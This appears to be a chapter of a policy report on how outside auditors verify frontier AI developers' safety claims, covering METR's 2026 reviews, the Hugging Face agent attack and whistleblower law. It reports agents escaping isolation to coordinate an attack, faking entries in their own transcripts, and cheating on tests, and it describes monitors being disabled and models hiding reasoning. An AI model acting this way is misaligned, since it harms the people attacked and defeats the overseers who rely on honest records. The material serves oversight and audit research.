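METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the most ambitious attempt so far to combine confidential information from several competing developers in one public document. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had proposed regular assessments of each company as a whole, rather than of single models, and a public industry assessment that combined them. Neal & Leroy (2026), METR's law firm, helped structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements.

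From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. All four companies gave METR the same kinds of evidence about their internal models, how they used and monitored them, and the pace of their progress. METR sorted this evidence under means, motive and opportunity. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also combined incidents the companies had reported privately with incidents from public documents and cheating it had seen in its own tests.

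METR next wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have METR redact or anonymise any of them. METR wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages, only after these decisions. This order prevents rivals from seeing a company's non-public information before the company has approved its publication.

The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report. This was progress, since some of METR's earlier agreements had included such a right. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

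Any company could also leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. If five companies had joined and the one with the weakest safeguards had left after seeing METR's conclusions about it, readers would have received a report on the other four without knowing that a fifth had joined. There is no evidence that this happened, but the lack of public notice would have hidden it. METR could have published the number of companies that started, though with so few frontier developers, readers might have guessed which one had left.

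In the report's redaction statement, METR said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement, and that it had removed a number of interesting supporting details without mentioning them individually.

METR was also unusually frank about relying on strong relationships with the companies. It wrote that this affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and decisions along the way. For example, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but readers can't check whether METR would have judged the same claims weak if they had been flattering.

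METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Comparison is the best reason to use a shared auditor, but the public got little of it here. A customer choosing between the four companies, or an official deciding which to question first, would need other sources. METR's choice is understandable in a voluntary pilot, because a company that expected to come last could have left. But if every later round follows the same rule, a company with poor safeguards will be able to use the industry's average to avoid scrutiny.

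A public ranking might have been unfair because METR's evidence was uneven. The report used results from METR's March attack on Anthropic's monitoring, a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. METR's researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR had done no comparable exercise at the other three companies, so a ranking could have made Anthropic look worse because it had allowed the test.

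A better start would be to compare practices that METR can check equally well at every company, such as whether the company monitors all of its internal agents. The companies could agree on the questions before anyone knows the answers. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, and it says future ones should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

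### What an average gives away

An auditor that can't publish each developer's figures may want to publish an average. But an average over four companies, each of which knows its own figure, conceals much less than an average over thousands of people.

Suppose four developers privately report 2, 5, 9 and 24 incidents in which an AI agent evaded its controls. The auditor publishes only the mean, which is 10. Each developer can multiply the mean by four to get the total of 40, subtract its own number, and divide the rest by three:

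| Developer's own count | Total for the other three | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 35 | 11.7 |
| 9 | 31 | 10.3 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.3 |

The developer with 24 incidents learns the most. Its three rivals have only 16 between them, so it knows that it has the highest count by a wide margin. The developer with two incidents learns that at least one rival has 13 or more, since three numbers that add up to 38 can't all be below 13. With only two participants, each could work out the other's exact count from the mean. If a developer reported 2 incidents and saw a mean of 13, it would know that the other had reported 24.

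If any three of the four participants shared their figures with each other, they could calculate the fourth exactly. Repeated reports create a similar problem. Suppose the developer with nine incidents drops out before the next report and the other counts stay the same. The new mean is 10.3, so the total is 31. Anyone who has both reports can subtract 31 from 40 to find the count of the developer that left, even if it left to keep that count private.

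Rounding helps somewhat. If the auditor rounds the mean to the nearest five and publishes "about 10", the total could be from 30 to 50. The developer with 24 incidents can work out only that the others average between 2 and 8.7. It can still tell that its count is well above their average, which may be what it most wanted to know. Including more developers would hide each one's count better, but there are few frontier developers to recruit.

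Removing names has the same weakness. If METR describes an incident at one of four companies without naming it, an outsider has four candidates, but each of the three uninvolved companies can rule itself out and has only three. An unusual detail could then identify the company. A statement about all the participants offers no anonymity. METR reported that none of the four companies' most capable models could do long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them out, which discloses something about the architecture of each one. Consent protects facts like this better than aggregation does, and under the pilot's procedure each company had to approve the disclosure of its own information.

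The auditor should therefore calculate what each participant could infer from a pooled figure before publishing it. It should also check whether the figure is meaningful, because the developer with 24 incidents may have the worst agents or the best monitoring and the most honest staff.

### Competition law

Pooling data can also create legal trouble if it helps rivals stop competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, and a safety audit has a legitimate purpose. The legal risk is highest when a few large companies exchange current or future plans that outsiders can't see.

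Competitors that share data through an intermediary can still face antitrust claims. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against oil companies that had allegedly shared salary data with the help of a consultant. The court considered how recent and specific the information was, and whether it was public. An AI auditor could play a similar role to the consultant if it collected plans from several developers and shared them among those developers.

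For many years companies also had a fairly clear safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the US authorities would not normally object. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set it out in 1996 guidance for health care, and companies in other industries came to rely on it too. It covered surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran the survey, the data was more than three months old, and at least five participants contributed to each published figure. No participant could account for more than 25% of a figure, and it had to be impossible to identify an individual participant's data from the results.

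The invented survey above would fail these tests. It has four participants, and one accounts for 24 of the 40 incidents, or 60%. Failing them would not have made the survey illegal, because the safe harbour covered prices and costs, and falling outside it only meant the authorities might look more closely. The numerical limits are still a useful check on whether an average is hiding anything.

Both agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, and the Justice Department called it outdated and too permissive. One of the department's concerns was that modern software can be used to draw useful conclusions from old or aggregated data that once seemed harmless. An auditor can no longer rely on meeting the five conditions and needs a lawyer's advice on each exchange of information.

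For AI audits, the subject of the data probably matters most. Competitors can learn little about what a company will charge or sell from a count of its safety incidents last year. Future release dates, planned computing capacity and prices are much riskier to share, and METR already puts release dates in its most sensitive category of company data. The risk of sharing safety budgets is less obvious, but if three developers learned that a fourth was spending half as much on testing as they were, they might all decide to spend less, and customers would get less safe products.

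Developers that used an auditor's data to agree to delay their models could face an antitrust challenge, even if the delay made the models safer. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence in 1978, when it ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers for banning competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

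An auditor can avoid most of this by collecting only what it needs for the safety question and giving each developer a private report about that developer alone. It can publish pooled findings to everyone at the same time, leaving out future prices and release plans. METR's pilot followed much of this pattern, with company-specific reports and a single public report. If a developer asks how its rivals are doing, the auditor should point it to the public report.

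## Verifying what a developer says about its own safety

Even an auditor with good access has to decide what to believe, because nearly everything it receives comes from the company whose claims it is checking, and even honest staff can be wrong about their own systems. Much of the work is therefore looking for evidence that nobody prepared for the auditor and finding out what is missing from the prepared material.

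### How much each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose a developer says it ran all its safety tests on the final version of a model before releasing it, and the model passed. The auditor could receive six kinds of evidence for this claim. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest, mainly by how much control the developer has over what the auditor sees.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
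|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion that the model passed | What the company is willing to say | Whether it is true |
| Written answers to the auditor's questions | Which tests, versions and dates the company means | Whether the person answering looked it up or guessed |
| Interviews with staff | How the testing went in practice, and which documents to ask for | Anything the interviewees did not see, have forgotten or are afraid to mention |
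| Internal documents from the time | What staff believed and decided before release | Whether the tests ran as the documents describe |
| Raw records, such as test logs | What the model did in each recorded test | Tests that nobody recorded, or that the developer left out |
| The auditor's own test | How the model behaves under conditions the auditor chose | What the developer did before release, and how the model behaves under other conditions |

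The ranking is rough, because the best evidence depends on the claim. Repeating the tests today shows the auditor whether the model passes them, but not whether the company ran them in time, for which a dated log would be better evidence. A private interview with an employee the auditor picked may reveal more than documents the company picked. An admission that hurts the company deserves more weight than a reassurance in the same form. A formal attestation exposes the company to more serious consequences if its statement is false, but gives the auditor no new way to check the statement.

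Two weaker kinds of evidence can be more useful together than either is alone if they come from different people. For example, an auditor can ask the company a question in writing, then ask the same question of an employee who has not seen the company's answer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR tried this in the first of its five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. That review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

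METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) split this conclusion into smaller claims and judged each on three dimensions. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was too confident in it. "Agreement" covers whether METR itself believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere. METR also graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem is one that probably affected the report's main conclusion.

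Separating a reviewer's agreement with a conclusion from the rigor of the developer's argument is useful because the reviewer may accept the conclusion for reasons the developer never gave. A reader who saw only "METR agrees" would not know whether Anthropic had made a good argument.

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on an evaluation during training. Another was that Anthropic had not withheld a special tool or setting that made the model more capable. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of a report can later say it didn't seem relevant, but this excuse is much weaker if the company has denied that fact in writing. METR also asked Anthropic to let its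 employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

One of Anthropic's checklist answers turned out to be doubtful. METR wanted to know how much training had rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone lied. The people who filled in the checklist probably believed the first answer, and it would have stood if METR had not followed up.

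The interviews were a weaker check than METR had planned. Anthropic asked on Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR wanted to interview people who had not seen the checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account did not substantially conflict with the answers, though one employee could easily be unaware of a problem that a different team knew about.

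METR could not check some of the evidence. To judge whether Claude Opus 4 was much more capable than the model before it, METR used Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", which is how much computation it would take to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic explained some of its method, but METR could not directly verify the numbers. METR also had to take Anthropic's word that no employee had reported a breach of the company's safety policy related to sabotage. Anthropic did let METR talk to one outside source, Apollo Research, about what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

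METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that simple misaligned reasoning might not need to appear in writing, so its absence from the text was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

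Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of its internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) uses a new label, "resolved by private correspondence", for problems where Anthropic's answer satisfied METR but did not appear in the report. METR is open about this, but readers have to trust both an answer they cannot see and METR's opinion of it.

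Some of the private answers raised new doubts. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic did a basic human review of those, which reassured METR considerably. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

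Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, and METR trusted this evidence least. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and recommended proper capability tests instead. The first answers were arguably more useful, since five of 16 experts thinking that a model may have reached a dangerous level is a reason to run such tests.

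In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It used different infrastructure and checking procedures for the two models, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Still, METR included the cheating among several examples of misbehaviour that suggested Anthropic's assessment might have missed similar ones.

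METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but rated the reasoning behind it as having significant problems. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record was not part of Anthropic's argument, and a model that is awaiting release or used only internally could not have one.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review. METR then reviewed the new version and dropped two significant problems and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it and so shows readers what Anthropic had originally thought was good enough.

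The next review, in May 2026, had a different result. Anthropic had argued in its Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument, then updated its review to cover the changes that Anthropic planned to make. Even the update, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A reader who accepted the claim would therefore be relying more on Anthropic's judgement than on the evidence in the report, though this doesn't mean that the risk was high.

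METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report separately, publishing its review of the misalignment section on 20 October 2026 and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. By then the evidence was getting old. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July and that METR had since evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

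Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so. An auditor working for the Trust would depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose claims it was checking.

### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated from each other during a hacking test, found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had to reconstruct what happened from records that were less orderly than a risk report, incomplete, and too large for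 them to read. The paper describes their findings and, at unusual length, their methods.

They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they were unsure how OpenAI had assembled the data and what was missing. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI said this would take too long to put together and chose to go ahead with the existing data, as long as the report described the gaps.

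OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and this time they measured how much activity was missing from their transcripts. They picked random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

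On 15 and 16 August, the researchers returned for a third visit. OpenAI gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. Some overlapped with the earlier ones, so the total came to about 1,300.

The fuller data changed their account of what had happened. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a project stage, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the other agents' work. They also found that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier scan had missed, and that at least 7% of the transcripts contained these entries. All the cases they noticed were obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

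If the auditors had stopped after two days, they would have worked from less than a third of the activity. OpenAI had also chosen the transcripts they had by then by searching for signs of intrusion, which mostly finds steps the company already knows about. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more data each time the auditors reported a gap. But they couldn't search its systems themselves, and a less cooperative company could have declined to extend the visit.

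Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three researchers used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check closely. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

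GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A second model from another company would have been an obvious safeguard, and METR had told Anthropic in March to use several different models, with human checks, for important reviews. If OpenAI had not wanted a competitor's model to read its transcripts, it could have run an openly available one on its own computers, though a weaker model might have made more mistakes.

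The investigation also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The researchers could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs, but the researchers had not seen it beforehand or agreed to confirm its claims, so the two reports should not count as confirming each other.

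A record of earlier incidents would have helped show whether there was a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. METR had given Anthropic similar advice in October 2025, saying that a claim to have found no concerning incidents would be more convincing if the company put more effort into gathering and documenting them.

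### What a sample can show

Auditors who can't read all of a company's records usually read a sample. If 1% of the records show a problem, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is about 37% (0.99^100). For a sample of 300, it is about 5%.

| Share of records with a problem | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
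| 1% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

An auditor who finds no problems in 300 randomly chosen records can conclude that the true rate of problems is probably below 1%. A collection of a million records could still contain several thousand problems.

None of these figures hold if the developer chose the records. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 records show a problem, and it leaves those out. The auditor could read all 9,900 others and find nothing. Something like this can happen even if the developer is honest. Its software might skip any run that crashed, and those may be the runs where the model was doing something strange.

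To keep the developer from controlling which records the auditor sees, the developer should provide a numbered list of every record before learning which ones the auditor wants. The auditor then picks from the list with its own random numbers. If the developer can't produce a record, the auditor should treat that as a problem until someone explains why the record is missing. The auditor should also spread its choices over the whole list. An auditor who reads 100 records from each of three random days has read 300 records, but if the problem occurs on only one day in a hundred, there is a 97% chance that none of the three was a bad day.

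Reading mistakes also make a sample less informative. If 1% of records contain a problem, an auditor who checks 300 of them without error has a 5% chance of finding nothing. That chance rises to 22% if the auditor uses an AI reader that misses half of the problems. The auditor can estimate the AI's error rate by having people reread some of the records.

Small surveys have the same limitation. Even if Anthropic had randomly chosen the 16 staff it surveyed and accepted their first answers, zero positive answers would have been compatible with about one in six of all its staff thinking the model was that capable.

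Sampling works badly for rare events where a single case matters. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearer 100%. A monitor that covers a random 10% of sessions has a 90% chance of missing an incident that happens only once. Such a sample may be acceptable for estimating how often a model cuts corners, but it is not a good basis for saying that a model has never tried to do something catastrophic.

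An auditor can also use a random sample to test whether a set of records is complete, but only if there is a second source to compare the records with. The Hugging Face investigators had two records of the same events, the message board and the agents' transcripts. On their last visit, they again drew 100 random messages and looked for who wrote them. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote the message and another six to a likely author, but could not find the source of the last one.

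From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, although an auditor might also see one failure in 100 if the true figure were only about 95%. They estimated that the transcripts captured less of the activity itself, a bit over 90%, because many had gaps or ended too early. The test also would not have revealed that an agent was missing from the transcripts if it took part in the attack without ever writing on the board. The researchers did find agents communicating elsewhere, though their scans suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

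### Signed logs and attested computation

Cryptography can help an auditor check whether someone has altered a record. A program calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. In a signed log, each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the system signs the result with a secret key. If someone later edits or deletes an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match.

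A developer that holds the key could still rewrite the entire log and sign it again. It can rule that out by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour. The fingerprint does not reveal what the log contains, so the developer could start sending it long before agreeing to an audit.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July but later disclosed that agents had gained administrator permissions by 19 July on the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed any earlier messages but could not rule it out. Hourly outside fingerprints from 8 July onwards would have let them check. The fingerprints would not have recovered the activity missing from the transcripts, though, and a signed log would have preserved the agents' faked entries along with the real ones.

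Attested computation lets an auditor check that a developer ran the test it reports. The developer loads the model and the test into a secure enclave, the protected part of a computer described earlier. The chip calculates a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. By checking the signature, the auditor can confirm that a particular program ran on a particular model and produced a particular result.

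Researchers have shown that this works on a modest scale. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available model, inside an enclave. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, applies a similar idea to training. A model tends to do slightly better for a while on examples it has just seen, so a verifier with copies of the model saved during training can test whether the developer used the data it claims. These methods caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, but on models far smaller than those frontier companies now train.

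These methods can show that a record is genuine but not that it is complete. A developer could run a test ten times and hand over only the best result, with a valid signature. It could also put one model in the enclave while its staff use another. The auditor can reduce the first risk by having the developer commit to a list of tests in advance. It can reduce the second by comparing the fingerprint of the model in the enclave with those of the models in use, but only for the models it knows about.

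To find activity that a developer has not recorded, an auditor needs to measure something the activity requires, such as computing time. If a company's chips were busy for a million hours and its logs account for 950,000, the company needs to explain the other 50,000. This is a reasonable way to look for a hidden training run, which needs many chips for a long time. It is much less useful for finding one agent that misbehaved for an afternoon, because that would use less computing time than the normal error in the company's totals.

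## Sharing safety concerns that have not been verified

People often have to decide whether to pass on a claim before anyone has finished checking it. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack visited OpenAI three times in the summer of 2026, and later data changed part of their early account. A warning to other companies after the first visit might have been useful, but it would have contained mistakes.

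A claim is unverified if nobody independent of its source has checked it. It may still be true, and waiting for proof can leave people exposed to a suspected danger. Sharing it too early can cause a false alarm or break a promise of confidentiality. The balance between these risks depends on who shares the claim and with whom. A developer that gives early results to an auditor under contract risks little. An employee who talks to the same auditor may lose their job, and an auditor who warns a second developer may reveal the first developer's secrets.

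### Early results from a developer

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. The company's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives GPT-5 as an example. Outside groups tested how long it could work unaided, whether it schemed or deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Results on an early version are provisional because the company may change the model before releasing it.

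Waiting to verify a safety concern is usually riskier than sharing one that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a developer gets a worrying result three weeks before a release and spends two weeks verifying it. The auditor then has one week to repeat the test, which may not be enough. If the developer shares the result immediately and it turns out to come from a broken test script, the auditor has lost a few days. The breach of confidence is also small, because the auditor has already promised secrecy. But even an early result reveals that a model exists and what it may be able to do, so only the people working on the audit should see it.

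A developer could also share early results selectively, telling an auditor that a model passed a test but not that a later version failed. Honest early answers can also be wrong, as Anthropic found when METR asked for details about how training had affected its model's written reasoning. The developer should therefore say which version it tested, what it has not yet checked, and when it will send an update. The auditor should keep the first result even after a correction, because the reason for the change may matter.

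A developer shouldn't be able to keep a result out of the report forever by calling it "preliminary". The developer and auditor can agree on a date after which the auditor may treat the latest version as final and report it under the usual publication terms.

### What an employee tells an auditor

An employee may be the only person willing to mention that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. The same employee may have misunderstood what happened, or may resent a manager. An auditor that insists on proof before investigating will probably never get any, because it would find the proof by investigating. It makes sense to investigate on fairly thin evidence and to require much more before publishing, since publishing a mistaken claim can accuse innocent people, while investigating one wastes some hours.

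The attestation rule in Apollo Research's 2026 agreement with OpenAI makes roughly this distinction. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it has independent evidence or OpenAI's attestation.

In the case of the switched-off monitor, Apollo would first look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found one, it could publish that finding without asking OpenAI for an attestation. If the records were missing or Apollo could not access them, it could ask for one. If OpenAI then formally stated that the monitor had been off, Apollo could cite the statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not the employee's account. Apollo calls its rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot.

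There is a good case for the rule because it keeps rumours out of a report that readers will take seriously and makes the company responsible for the accuracy of what it confirms. It may also encourage staff to speak more freely, since a careless remark won't appear in print.

The main weakness is that readers learn very little from a refusal. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to ten claims that employees have made, six of which are true. OpenAI attests to three of the true ones and declines the other seven. Three of those seven are also true, but readers can't tell which. Legal caution will lead to more refusals. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A company facing that lawsuit has a reason to avoid formal admissions, even about facts it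 would willingly discuss in private.

OpenAI could make refusals more informative by giving one of a few standard reasons: the claim is false, the company can't establish whether it is true, or it won't comment. OpenAI and Apollo could also agree in advance how precisely Apollo may describe what OpenAI declined to confirm. "OpenAI declined an attestation about monitoring" is much less useful than "OpenAI declined to confirm that monitoring ran all weekend".

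Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, so a question about one weekend and one monitor might identify the employee. Apollo should get that person's consent before asking, or wait until it can ask the question along with several others. If the employee refuses, Apollo can still look for records that would support the claim.

An auditor that is unable to publish an allegation can still report it to a board. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns directly to the committee if the normal appeals aren't enough. A committee that learns a record is missing can order managers to find it. Customers would still not know about the allegation, but it would reach someone with authority over the people it concerns.

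### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Journal's unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

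Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI cited their communication with outside safety organisations when it fired them. In an X post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

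Wang said OpenAI fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter all three published on 8 October, she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and then told an executive.

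The letter also denies that the three were the source for an article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's Astra model. It says they communicated with outside groups in coordination with board members and senior executives. They feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

OpenAI rejects this version of events. On 1 October it said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. On 9 October it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust"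 beyond what their letter described, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said that it does not fire people for raising concerns and that it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. The three have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers, and Wang herself concedes that she opened an email she wasn't supposed to see. But OpenAI hasn't specified its accusation, so they can't easily answer it. Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a rule about handling documents while giving an auditor honest and important help. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment.

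OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst of the three employees' fears did not come true. But the agreement's scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and all three have said that the structure of the November pilots makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

The dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to auditors even if OpenAI was right about all three, because it hasn't said publicly exactly what they did wrong. According to the letter, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown, so many people there may have worries an auditor would want to hear. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but publishing rules on what staff may tell an auditor, with examples, would be more useful. It could do that without discussing the three people.

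Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats responded to the firings on 31 October by asking Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. They also asked him to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and includes protections specifically for AI workers. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report activities that pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,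 or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

Employees may also report violations of the Act itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer commits in its framework to running a test before release and then skips it, an employee could report that without having to argue that lives are at risk.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" the information, so the law can protect someone whose unverified claim later turns out to be false. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In a retaliation case, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

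SB 53 lists who may receive a protected report: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Private auditors aren't on the list. If Korbak told his managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, SB 53 might protect those warnings, but it would probably not protect the same warnings made to METR, even though he was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation.

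The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has a similar gap. As Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, the bill would protect workers only when they report to federal officials, Congress or people inside the company. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

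| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Does it cover a private auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, authorised colleagues | No |
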